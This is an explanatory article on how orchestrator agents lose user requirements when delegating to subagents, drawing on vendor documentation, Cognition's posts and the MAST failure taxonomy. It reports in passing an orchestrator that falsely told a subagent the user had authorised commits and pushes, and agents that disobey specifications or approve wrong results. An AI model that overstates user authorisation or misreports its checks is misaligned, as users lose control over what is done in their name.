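# Requirements lost when orchestrator agents delegate to subagents

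## How orchestrators delegate and where a requirement can be lost

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads its input, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and repeats until it produces a final answer. In some systems, one agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request, splits it into subtasks and assigns them to other agents, called subagents. Each subagent sends back a result, and the orchestrator combines the results into one answer. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work this way on larger tasks, and so can research tools that search many sources at once.

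A user's request usually contains requirements, meaning anything the result must satisfy, including limits and prohibitions. The system's standing rules may add more. Together, these make up the full specification, which the orchestrator can normally see. A subagent usually sees only a brief, the message in which the orchestrator describes its subtask. If a requirement is missing from the brief, the subagent can follow the brief exactly and still return something the user cannot use.

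### The delegation cycle

In an invented example, a user asks for a table of the rules on short-term rentals in Lisbon, Prague and Copenhagen, and sets four conditions: use only official sources, give the rules in force on 1 March 2026, state the fines in euros, and mark any unconfirmed entry.

The cycle begins when the orchestrator reads the request. Its context, the text a model can use when it produces its next output, contains the user's message, any earlier conversation and the developer's instructions. At this point, the context includes all four conditions.

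Next, the orchestrator splits the task by city, the obvious way to divide it, and gets three subtasks. In many current products, a model decides how to split the task as it works. In OpenAI's guide to multi-agent requests, a "root agent" creates subagents, messages them, waits for them and writes the final answer, so the customer's own software does not have to coordinate the work. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured design, an open-source framework in which a model first draws up a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and a conventional scheduler then runs the graph. The scheduler keeps execution orderly but cannot add a requirement that the model left out of the graph.

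The orchestrator then writes a brief for each subagent. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the main agent writes a message summarising the task, and the subagent works from that message. This happens even when users name the subagent they want, because their message still goes to the main agent, which writes the subagent's prompt. In the example, the orchestrator sends the Lisbon subagent a single line: "Find the rental rules and fines in Lisbon." The other two briefs differ only in the name of the city.

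The subagents now work, often at the same time. When each one finishes, it returns a message, called its report, to the orchestrator. Anthropic notes in the guide to its software kit for building agents that a subagent's tool calls and intermediate results stay in the subagent's own conversation, and only the final message goes back. The Lisbon subagent finds a clear and accurate guide that a letting agency wrote for American owners. It reports today's rules, with the fines in US dollars. The report does not mention that one of the fines appears in no other source, but it is a correct answer to the brief.

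The orchestrator then merges the three reports and may reword them. Anthropic warns that the parent agent may summarise a subagent's report, and advises developers who want the original text to include an instruction to preserve it. The merged table has a row for each city and columns for rules and fines, with no empty cells. The orchestrator presents the table and declares the task done, often just by sending its final message.

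The table looks finished, and all four conditions are unmet. (A fifth requirement, that the rentals be short-term, was missing from the brief too. The subagent happened to guess it.)

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and delegation rules, and it tracks whether subagents have stopped. Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit. OpenAI cautions developers that a completed "wait" action does not mean the subagent has finished its task. These signals describe the state of the run and would not show that the Lisbon fines came from a letting agency.

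### Why subagents start with a fresh context

Developers often prefer to give each subagent a fresh context rather than the whole conversation, partly for speed. Independent subtasks can run in parallel, so the batch takes only as long as its slowest subtask. Parallel work does not strictly need fresh contexts, but separate ones keep the Prague search from filling up the Lisbon agent's context.

A stronger reason to delegate is that long contexts cause problems of their own. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page about delegation in Codex, describes how useful information gets buried under logs and other intermediate output, and how performance degrades as less relevant material piles up. It recommends moving noisy work to subagents and getting summaries back. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a customer's full order history and the main agent receives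 only the 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) it needs. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that a fresh context helps a reviewer because it can criticise a design without contradicting its own earlier choices.

Lower cost is a weaker argument for delegating. Each subagent works with a shorter input, and a developer can run simple subtasks on a cheaper model. But OpenAI states that subagent workflows in Codex use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs, because every subagent does its own model and tool work. Anthropic also notes that a subagent with a copy of the conversation costs less than a fresh one when the task needs the same background, since it can reuse text the system has already processed.

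Developers disagree about whether isolated subagents are a good idea. Where a system isolates them, the brief is often their only source for what the user wants. Anthropic tells developers that the prompt is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it should include any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. OpenAI advises keeping Codex's main agent focused on requirements, decisions and final outputs. This is a sensible way to protect the main agent's context, but it leaves the requirements with one agent while another does the work that must satisfy them.

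Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic's engineers on what a brief should contain: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, asks for the exact question, the files or sources the subagent may use, the tools and actions it may take, the return format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The Lisbon brief contains only the question. The four conditions it left out each had an obvious place in Soldani's list: official sources under permitted sources, euros under the return format, the date under success criteria, and the marking of unconfirmed entries under uncertainty.

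### Inherited and shared context

Some subagents receive more than a brief. Claude Code has a variant called a fork, which copies the entire conversation so far and then works separately. In recent versions, the main agent can start a fork itself by default. OpenAI's multi-agent interface has a setting, `fork_turns`, that lets the orchestrator decide case by case how much context to pass to a subagent. A Lisbon subagent that inherited the conversation would have all four conditions in its context. It would also have material unrelated to Lisbon, and a fork that reviews earlier work has already seen the conversation about it, so its review is less independent.

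In another design, a second agent takes over the conversation. In OpenAI's agent software kit, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation by default, although a developer can filter it. *Multi Agent*, a page from the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a similar default, except that the software removes system messages, which carry the developer's standing instructions. It removes them because they can confuse an agent with different tools or objectives. A requirement that appears only in a system message would therefore not reach the next agent.

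Both organisations call this transfer a "handoff". The word can also mean any point at which one agent continues from a message another agent wrote, such as a brief or a report. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes transferring a conversation from a manager-style arrangement, in which the main agent calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer. The rental example uses the manager-style arrangement.

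Agents can also share files while their contexts remain separate. In one of OpenAI's interfaces, the coordinator and its subagents share a filesystem. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a more deliberate use of shared files by a team of agents built to turn a theorem from physics into a proof that a computer can check. An orchestrator assigned the tasks and combined the results, while a shared document, the "blueprint", recorded the specification for the whole project, including assumptions and conventions that applied to every part. The equivalent for the rental table would be a file listing the four conditions. The orchestrator would still have to write them into the file correctly, and each subagent would have to open it.

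### The points of loss

Between the user's request and the finished table, there are five points at which a requirement can drop out or its absence can go unnoticed:

1. The split assigns the requirement to no subtask. The orchestrator divides the work by city, and "fines in euros" belongs to no city in particular. If the Prague fines come back in koruna and the Copenhagen fines in kroner, some agent has to convert them, preferably at rates from the same day. No agent has that job.
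2. The brief omits the requirement. The orchestrator's plan may be for every subagent to keep to official sources, but the one-line brief contains nothing about sources.
3. The brief alters or softens it. "Official sources only" turns into "use reliable sources, official where possible", or "as in force on 1 March 2026" turns into "current". The subagent does receive a requirement, but it is no longer the user's.
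4. The report does not disclose that the requirement is unmet. Suppose a better brief did demand official sources. The subagent cannot open the city's website, takes a figure from a law firm's page instead, and returns the figure alone. To the orchestrator it looks like any other figure.
5. The orchestrator checks the merge against the briefs and not against the request. It asked for rules and fines in three cities, it now has rules and fines in three cities, and it stops.

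Handoff loss occurs when the sender has a requirement but the receiver never gets it in usable form. The simplest case is a requirement left out of the brief. Softening a requirement also counts, because a subagent told to do something "where possible" cannot tell that the original requirement said "only".

The split loses a requirement only when no subagent receives it and the orchestrator does not handle it either. For example, if the orchestrator converts all the fines during the merge, the Lisbon subagent's brief does not need to mention euros, though the subagent does need to report which currency it found.

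Incomplete subagent reports and weak merge checks can let an earlier loss through or hide a problem that arose inside a subtask. Several points can fail in the same run, as in the rental example, where the briefs lack the conditions and the final check can compare the table only with those briefs. A check against the original request would catch the dollar figures, but it would catch the use of a letting agency only if the report named its source.

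### Two failures that look the same from outside

A user who wanted official sources but receives a table based on a letting agency's guide cannot tell why. The requirement may have been lost in the handoff. Or the orchestrator may never have had it, perhaps because the user did not write it down or wrote it in an earlier session that the agent could not see. The subagent may also have disobeyed a brief that required official sources, using the agency's guide even though the city's own page was available.

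Telling these apart requires a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent system's messages and actions in one run. Two facts from the trace are usually enough.

| Failure | Was the requirement in the orchestrator's context when it wrote the brief? | Was it in the brief? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement never obtained | No | No |
| Handoff loss | Yes | No, or only in altered form |
| Disobedience | Yes | Yes |

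The timing in the middle column matters because an orchestrator can lose a requirement before it delegates anything. When a conversation grows too long, a harness may cut off the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that both methods can silently remove a constraint that the user stated early on and that still applies. The constraint remains near the top of the trace, but the orchestrator no longer has it when writing its briefs, so better instructions on how to write them would not have helped.

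Each case needs a different remedy. An orchestrator that never had the requirement needs to ask the user, or needs a harness that keeps the original request in its context. If the requirement was lost in the handoff, the remedy is a fuller brief or re-grounding, which means showing a later agent the original request beside the message it received. A fuller brief or re-grounding probably won't help much when a subagent ignores a clear instruction, because it may well ignore the same instruction in the original request.

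An incomplete trace can make it hard to tell whether a requirement was lost in the handoff or the subagent disobeyed it. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, which it deletes after 30 days by default. OpenAI's multi-agent interface returns messages between agents to the customer in encrypted form. A developer can see in that output that the orchestrator created a Lisbon subagent, and can read the final table, but cannot read the brief.

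### Why requirements on the whole task are more exposed

Suppose the user had also written, "For Lisbon, include the registration procedure." An orchestrator that splits the work by city has an obvious place for this requirement, the Lisbon brief, and has to write it only once. "Official sources only" applies to all three cities, so the orchestrator has to copy it into every brief.

Four conditions copied into briefs for three cities make twelve copies. If an orchestrator included each copy nine times out of ten, and omissions were independent, all twelve would arrive in only about 28 percent of runs (0.9 to the power of 12). The nine-in-ten figure is illustrative, and real omissions are unlikely to be independent, since an orchestrator tends to write similar briefs for similar subtasks. Codex has an experimental batch tool that goes further and gives every worker the same instruction template,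 changing only the details of each worker's item. If the template omits a condition, no worker receives it, and this can be harder to notice than a single bad brief because no row in the finished table looks different from the rest.

Requirements must be copied again at each further layer of delegation. Claude Code lets subagents create their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A subagent in the middle writes its briefs from the brief it received, so it cannot restore what the orchestrator left out unless it can also see the original request.

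A missing requirement of this kind is also hard to notice in the result. Omitting Copenhagen leaves an empty row in the table, but every cell is still filled if the orchestrator omits the date. Some requirements concern the relation between the parts, such as a single definition of "short-term" for all three cities. A subagent that is given only Lisbon can't check these, so the orchestrator has to check them when it merges the results.

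According to Anthropic's documentation, most Claude Code subagents start by loading CLAUDE.md, the file where developers keep project rules. Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, skip it to keep research fast and inexpensive. Anthropic reasons that most rules do not need to reach these subagents because the main agent still has them when it reads the results. If a subagent does need a rule, such as an instruction to ignore a certain directory, Anthropic advises the user to restate it when asking the main agent to delegate.

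That reasoning works for requirements the orchestrator can apply to a finished report, such as converting fines into euros, but not for requirements on how the subagent does the job. By the time the orchestrator reads the Lisbon report, the subagent has already chosen its sources. The orchestrator can still reject the figures or ask the subagent to look again, but only if the report includes enough about where the figures came from.

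## What developers of delegating agents report

Companies that build delegating agents have published accounts of what went wrong in their systems and what they changed. Anthropic and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, each published one in June 2025, a day apart, with titles that seemed to recommend opposite things.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of its Claude assistant. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, reads its subagents' reports and can then start more subagents or compile an answer. A separate agent then adds the citations.

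At first, Anthropic let the orchestrator write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Subagents given such briefs often misread the task or ran the same searches as other subagents. With this one, one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the orchestrator to write the four-part brief that Willison quotes: objective, output format, tools and sources, and task boundaries.

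The briefs were clearly vague, but Anthropic doesn't give the user's question, so it's unclear whether the handoff lost a requirement. If the user asked about the current shortage, the orchestrator left the period out of the briefs. If the user named no period, the orchestrator had none to pass on, and the briefs lacked only a division of labour.

The four fields would cover some requirements that apply to a whole request. In the rental example, "official sources only" fits under guidance on sources, and "fines in euros" fits under output format. The date has no field, although the orchestrator could put it in the objective. A shared definition of "short-term" is harder to place, because it must apply to all three cities, while task boundaries separate one subagent's work from another's. Prohibitions could also go under task boundaries, but Anthropic does not list them.

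Even where a requirement has an obvious field, a brief can have all four fields filled in and still omit it.

Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms over more authoritative sources, such as academic PDFs, that ranked lower in search results. Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' prompts, which helped. A rule in a subagent's standing prompt reaches it without the orchestrator having to copy it, but the developer has to know the rule in advance. That works for a general preference for good sources, but not for a cut-off date that only one user needs.

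The system also saves the orchestrator's research plan to external memory so that the plan survives when the software truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. A condition that the user stated may still be lost if the orchestrator never wrote it into the plan.

Anthropic suggests that subagents save some kinds of output, such as code and reports, to files or another external store and return only a reference to the orchestrator. It describes this as a way to reduce the "game of telephone". The orchestrator doesn't retype the output, so it can't introduce copying errors. However, the technique doesn't prevent requirements from being lost in the brief, and the orchestrator must open the file before it can check the work against the user's request.

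Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research evaluation. It has since replaced both models. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. The company attributes the benefit mainly to using enough tokens on the problem. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports a much smaller gain, 2.8%, for a later model on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp.

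None of these figures measures lost requirements. Anthropic introduced the fuller briefs alongside other changes, including limits on the number of subagents, better tool descriptions and new search strategies, and it gives no before-and-after result for the briefs. Its account is good evidence that short briefs caused problems and that its engineers responded with longer ones, but it doesn't establish how much of the system's later performance came from that change.

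### Cognition's Flappy Bird example

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a post on Cognition's blog, Yan (2025) argued that splitting work among parallel agents was fragile even with good instructions. His main example is hypothetical. A user asks for a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The orchestrator tells one subagent to build "a moving game background with green pipes and hit boxes" and another to build "a bird that you can move up and down".

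The first subagent produces a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. Neither subtask mentions Flappy Bird, so each result is a reasonable interpretation of its subagent's instructions. The final agent then has to combine the two mismatched parts.

Yan argues against simply sending every subagent the original task along with its subtask, because in a real product the original task is seldom the whole specification. The user has usually exchanged several messages with the agent, which may also have read files or called other tools to decide how to split the work. Any of those details could change what a subtask means. Including "build a Flappy Bird clone" in each brief would tell both subagents which game to copy, but if the user mentioned in a third message that the game must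 run on an old phone, the briefs would leave that out.

Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces between agents, not only individual messages. In his example, this fails too. The subagents have the whole history up to the split, but they work at the same time and cannot see each other's output. The bird and the background come back in different visual styles. The user never specified a style, so each subagent had to pick one. Yan concludes that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results.

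The two versions fail for different reasons. In the first, the orchestrator had the game's name, Flappy Bird, but left it out of both briefs, which is handoff loss. In the second, nobody had chosen a style, so the orchestrator had none to pass on. The parts still had to match, but neither subagent could check that alone. Re-grounding could repair the first failure. To prevent the second, one agent has to choose the style before the work starts or do both parts itself.

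Yan's objection to copying the original task is also stronger when the requirements build up over a long conversation. In the rental example, all four conditions are in a single message, so copying that message into each brief would deliver them.

Yan concedes that the Flappy Bird example may seem contrived, and he reports no run in which it happened. The same post also gives an example from real products. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and hand that description to a small model, which rewrote the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the instructions were slightly ambiguous, even though the task was much smaller than building a game. By 2025, according to Yan, developers more often had a single model decide on the edit and make it in one step.

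He mainly recommended using a single agent that works through the task in sequence. For tasks too long for one context, he proposed a separate model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. He warned that this is hard to get right, and Cognition had trained a smaller model to do it. Compression carries some of the same risk as delegation, because a summary can omit a requirement just as a subagent's brief can.

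### Where the two companies agreed and differed

Both companies blamed errors on agents that lacked context. Anthropic said multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding tasks. Cognition was building a coding agent, so the two posts conflict less than their titles suggest.

Anthropic and Yan differed on whether a good brief is enough. Anthropic kept the isolated subagents and improved the instructions the orchestrator gave them. Yan doubted that any single message could be enough, because the sender can't know in advance which details will matter.

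LangChain (2025), which makes software for building agents, compared the two posts the following week and attributed their difference to the type of work. It argued that agents can read in parallel fairly safely because conflicting findings do less damage than conflicting pieces of code or text, which may not fit together. It noted that Anthropic's system splits the searching among several agents but has one agent write the final report.

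The distinction explains why Cognition worried more about parallel work, but it is less useful for predicting where a requirement will be lost. All three subagents in the rental example only read, yet all four conditions are still unmet. A research subagent that is not told the date may return a coherent answer about the wrong month, and nothing in the other reports would contradict it.

Developers have also begun to let subagents edit files in parallel, within limits. According to Yan, Claude Code's subagents in June 2025 never worked in parallel with the main agent and usually only answered questions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) suggests having three subagents update three files at once, but advises against letting two edit the same file. OpenAI's Codex guidance recommends parallel agents for reading-heavy work and more care when several agents edit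 code.

### Cognition's later designs

Ten months after his first post, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had begun to use several agents successfully, within limits. He wrote that only one agent should make changes, but others could contribute ideas and criticism. He described three arrangements, which differ in how context passes between agents.

Cognition had one agent write code and another review it, and found that this worked best when the reviewer started without any of the coding agent's context. In code written by Devin, the reviewer found an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), and Cognition classed about 58% of them as severe. Yan's explanation is that a reviewer with a short context can concentrate on the code and question decisions the first agent took for granted, including mistakes in the user's own instructions.

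However, Yan notes that a reviewer like this has to work backwards from the code without the specification. It may find a security flaw or an unhandled case but miss that the coding agent left out a feature the user asked for, because the code may not look wrong without it. Cognition relies on the coding agent to compare the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions, so that the two agents don't disobey the user or do work nobody requested. This comparison can filter out unwanted findings but can't add ones the reviewer missed.

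The second arrangement, which Cognition calls a "smart friend", lets a cheaper model consult a more capable one. If the cheaper model chooses what to share, the stronger model may give advice without important information. Cognition addressed this by passing on a copy of the full context and encouraging the cheaper model to ask broad questions, such as what to do next. The stronger model also often guessed what a file contained when the cheaper model had never opened it. Cognition wanted the stronger model to tell the cheaper one to read the file and ask again.

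The third arrangement comes closest to the delegation cycle. A "manager" Devin splits a large project into pieces, starts "child" Devins to work on them, and coordinates the results. Yan reports several problems. Managers gave overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when the managers did not know the code well. They also acted as though their children shared their state, which was not the case. Children did not, by default, send back discoveries that the manager should have passed on to the others. Cognition was still working on all of these problems when Yan wrote.

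The second problem could plausibly cause requirements to be lost at handoff, because an orchestrator that treats a requirement as already known to the subagent may not write it down. The first problem shows that longer instructions can also do harm, because a manager that dictates the method may turn its own guesses into requirements. Yan gives no rates for either problem and does not explain how the one-writer rule applies when several children carry out parts of a project.

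By 2026 each company had adopted part of the other's approach. Cognition's managers send written instructions to separate agents, which Yan had advised against the year before. Claude Code's forks share context in nearly the way he had asked for.

### Official guidance on briefs

According to current documentation from several developers, the delegating agent is responsible for choosing what a subagent needs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tells users that subagents start with a clean context and that the parent agent includes relevant information in the prompt. This is the intended behavior, and the parent still has to judge which information is relevant.

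IBM's documentation for its coding assistant, Bob, is more explicit about requirements. By default, a Bob subagent receives none of the earlier conversation. Bob can switch on a setting that passes the conversation along if the subagent needs to understand "prior decisions, constraints, or preferences". IBM treats constraints as a reason to share the history, whereas under Anthropic's four-part brief the orchestrator would write them out. But Bob must first recognise that a constraint matters to the subtask, and an agent that overlooked the constraint when writing a brief might also overlook it when choosing the setting.

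OpenAI advises Codex users to explain, when prompting for subagent work, how to divide the task, whether to wait for all the agents, and what output to return. It does not mention limits or conditions that every subagent must follow, so a user who followed this advice could still be relying on Codex to pass them on without being told to.

In its 2026 guide to subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic asks users to state the scope, say which tasks can run in parallel, and describe the output they want. Two of the guide's examples also show how to share requirements through files. In the update of three files mentioned above, each subagent is to follow the pattern in a fourth file, so the orchestrator can point to that file instead of describing the same conventions three times.

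The other example is a sequence of three subagents. The first designs an interface and writes the specification to a file, the second builds from that file, and the third tests the result. The file prevents any rewording between stages, but if the first subagent leaves out a requirement, the second never sees it, and the third has no reason to test for it unless somebody also shows it the user's request.

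Claude Opus 5 starts subagents more readily than its predecessors, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic advises developers to give the model the complete specification at the start, but also to limit delegation because of its cost. Delegating less also means fewer briefs to get wrong. Anthropic further advises removing instructions to use subagents for checking work, because the model already checks its own. This seems at odds with Cognition's experience with reviewers, although the two companies were describing different models and products.

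### Restrictions that do not depend on the brief

Some products enforce certain restrictions through the harness, so the orchestrator doesn't have to mention them. In Codex, subagents inherit the session's sandbox policy, which limits what their commands can do. OpenAI says if a subagent needs fresh approval and no person is available to give it, the action fails and the parent workflow receives an error. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules to subagents, so a rule that blocks `git push`, the command that uploads code changes, applies even if the orchestrator leaves it out of the brief.

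A harness can also add instructions to every subagent. In non-interactive runs, Anthropic lets developers append text to the system prompt of every Claude Code subagent except forks, including subagents that other subagents start. A developer could put "use only official sources" there once instead of relying on an orchestrator to repeat it.

These mechanisms suit some requirements better than others. Software can block a command, but it can't easily block a search result that describes the law as it stood in the wrong month. Appended text reaches the subagent, but the developer or some program must first work out which requirements to append.

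Standing instructions can also fail to reach a subagent. Vaughan (2026) reported in March, in a personal blog post titled *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas*, that Codex's tool for starting subagents had no way to select a custom agent that the user had defined in a file. Codex could therefore start a generic worker without the instructions a user had written for a security reviewer. Vaughan's workaround was to paste the instructions into the brief. OpenAI's later documentation describes loading custom agents from such files, so the company may have fixed the problem.

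Claude Code also limits what a subagent can do about an incomplete brief. It removes the tool for asking the user a question from every subagent except forks. Any other subagent that notices a gap can mention it in its report or, if it has a messaging tool, contact another agent.

### Incident reports

None of these developers describes a real incident in which an orchestrator left a restriction out of a brief and a subagent then broke it. That is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because companies choose which problems to write about and users usually see the final result without the brief. Such failures can also be harder to notice than duplicated work. Anthropic's engineers could see in the traces that two subagents had run the same searches, but a report that ignores one of the user's conditions can look finished. The developers also don't say how many briefs anyone examined,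 so readers can't calculate a failure rate from their accounts.

The closest case is a complaint about a brief that contained too much. In *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, Kolev (2026) described asking a specialised subagent to open pull requests for some finished changes. The subagent already had instructions for the team's pull request format. Cursor's main agent expanded the one-line request into a long brief with old task lists, a guessed branch name and its own outline for the pull request descriptions. Kolev said this confused the subagent and caused it to fail or ignore its original instructions.

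The subagent had the formatting requirement all along, so the handoff did not lose it. In the brief, the main agent added competing instructions and wrote that the user had authorised commits and pushes. Kolev had asked only for pull requests. Opening them normally involves both steps, but the main agent inferred the authorisation and presented it as the user's decision. An orchestrator could loosen a real restriction in the same way, without leaving anything out.

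A Cursor employee replied that the main agent was following its instructions to "provide a highly detailed task description with all necessary context", which are there because the subagent cannot see the user's message. The employee also suspected the model, which could sometimes ignore direct requests, and asked whether the problem persisted with other models. Cursor's instruction sensibly guards against the kind of one-line brief that caused trouble at Anthropic, but it may have contributed to the opposite problem here.

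Some omissions are harmless. Willison published a request he made to Claude Code and the brief it wrote for a search subagent. He wanted a page that compares versions of a text to mark the individual changed characters in a darker red or green. Claude Code asked the subagent to find the templates, scripts and styles behind that page, but didn't mention the darker colours. The subagent didn't need them because it could only search, and the main agent still had the request when it was time to edit the page. A count of every requirement missing from a brief would still include this one as lost.

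## What catalogues of failed runs show

Researchers have studied failures more systematically than developers have, collecting traces from many runs and sorting the failures into named types. A catalogue of failures can show how common each type it defines is, but the best-known one has no type for a requirement that the orchestrator had and left out of a subagent's brief.

### The MAST taxonomy

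*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a catalogue of failures called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The latest version, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks. The researchers counted a run as failed if the system did not achieve the task's intended objective. In an earlier version, six of the frameworks, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. Each used a different benchmark or model setup, so the rates don't show which framework is best.

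Four of the frameworks come closest to the delegation cycle. HyperAgent has a central planner that directs three specialised agents, AppWorld has a supervisor that directs agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify, and Magentic-One and OpenManus also have a hierarchy or a central agent. MetaGPT works like an assembly line, while ChatDev simulates a software company that goes through fixed phases of design, coding and testing. AG2 is a general toolkit for building agents, which the researchers tested on maths problems. MAST's overall figures therefore include runs in which no orchestrator decided what to tell a subagent.

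The NeurIPS version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its taxonomy on an analysis of 150 traces. The annotators noted the problems they saw, compared notes, and grouped similar problems, rather than starting with a list of failures. Three of them then labelled the same traces independently to test whether the definitions were clear.

The researchers' labels for the first five traces agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They rewrote, merged and split the definitions over several rounds until kappa reached 0.88. To label more traces, they used OpenAI's o1 language model, whose labels agreed with the human experts' at a kappa of 0.77. Kappa was 0.79 on two frameworks they had set aside while building the taxonomy.

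These scores show that people and the model apply the labels in much the same way, but a label may still not identify the cause of a failure. Two annotators can agree that a result breaks the user's instructions without checking what the agent was told.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
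| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
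| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so each is a share of all the failures labelled, and one run can contribute several. Disobeying the task specification therefore accounts for 11.8% of labelled failures, not 11.8% of runs. An earlier version, from April 2025, used about 200 traces and gave similar shares for the three groups (41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%).

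### Later counts on newer models

Developers have since replaced the models that MAST describes, so a newer measurement would be valuable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, January 2026) gives shares for all 14 modes, but these are almost certainly Cemri and colleagues' counts and not a replication. The paper studied agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, and it presents the shares as prevalence rates "across our trajectories". All 14 match MAST's October 2025 version, which would hardly happen with different models doing a different kind of task.

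The mix-up affects one of the paper's conclusions. Jha and colleagues argue that their design eliminates two groups of failures that make up over two-thirds of those observed, which is the sum of MAST's 44.2% and 23.5%.

They counted failures separately in their own runs, which used Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating steps was the most common failure for all three models, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash had fewer failures overall and was better at diagnosing faults. This is some evidence that better models make fewer of these mistakes, although Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't be enough, because even organisations of capable people fail when badly structured.

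Jha and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones, which MAST's shares cannot do. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so repetition may often be harmless. Incorrect verification differed much more:

| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
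| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this difference comes from how the label is defined, because any check that approves a wrong answer counts as incorrect. The figures are still useful for measuring how often an agent checked its work and missed the problem.

Each of these runs had only one agent. Even so, one of the most common failures was the agent acting against its own reasoning, which MAST classes as misalignment between agents. Annotators can evidently apply many of MAST's labels to runs that contain no handoff.

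### The modes closest to a lost requirement

Six of MAST's modes could plausibly involve a lost requirement:

- Disobeying the task specification: an agent or the whole system fails to meet the constraints or requirements of a task. The definition covers unclear or incomplete instructions as well as an agent's failure to apply clear ones.
- Loss of conversation history: the context is cut short unexpectedly, and the agent goes back to an earlier state of the conversation.
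- Failing to ask for clarification: an agent has unclear or incomplete information and goes ahead anyway.
- Withholding information: an agent has something important that could affect another agent's decisions and does not share it.
- No or incomplete verification: the system skips some or all of the checks on its result.
- Incorrect verification: the system checks, but the check does not catch the error.

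Together they account for about 40% of the labelled failures. The definitions don't support the conclusion that poor handoffs cause up to 40% of failures in multi-agent systems, or even the 11.8% labelled as disobeying the task specification.

### One label for two different failures

In one of MAST's examples, the user asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard chess notation, such as "Qd4". The finished game took the coordinates of the starting and ending squares instead. Cemri and colleagues label this as disobeying the task specification.

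The failure is disobedience if the coding agent was given the sentence about notation and ignored it. It is handoff loss if an earlier agent cut the request down to "a chess game for two players, with typed moves", because the coding agent could then follow its brief exactly and still write a game that requires coordinates. The user receives the same game in both cases, and an annotator gives it the same label.

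ChatDev's prompts give every agent the user's whole task, so disobedience is the more likely explanation, though the label alone doesn't show this. In a system whose subagents see only a brief, the same label might more often mean that a requirement was lost in the handoff. A share calculated across both kinds of system doesn't show how much of it comes from each kind.

Jha and colleagues describe this mode as an agent ignoring "explicit task instructions". This implies that the agent received the instructions, which MAST's definition does not require. A reader who relies only on their description would think the agent disobeyed instructions in every case.

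### Forgotten and withheld information

The label "loss of conversation history" is also ambiguous. It fits both an orchestrator that forgets one of the user's conditions before writing its briefs and an agent that forgets its own earlier work and repeats it. Neither case is handoff loss, because the label covers what an agent remembers, not what it passes on.

Withholding information sounds much closer to handoff loss, though in one of MAST's main examples a subagent withholds it from the orchestrator. In this AppWorld run, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the service required a phone number as the username but didn't tell the supervisor, and the login kept failing. The supervisor lacked a technical fact, whereas when an orchestrator leaves a condition out of a brief, the subagent lacks something the user wanted.

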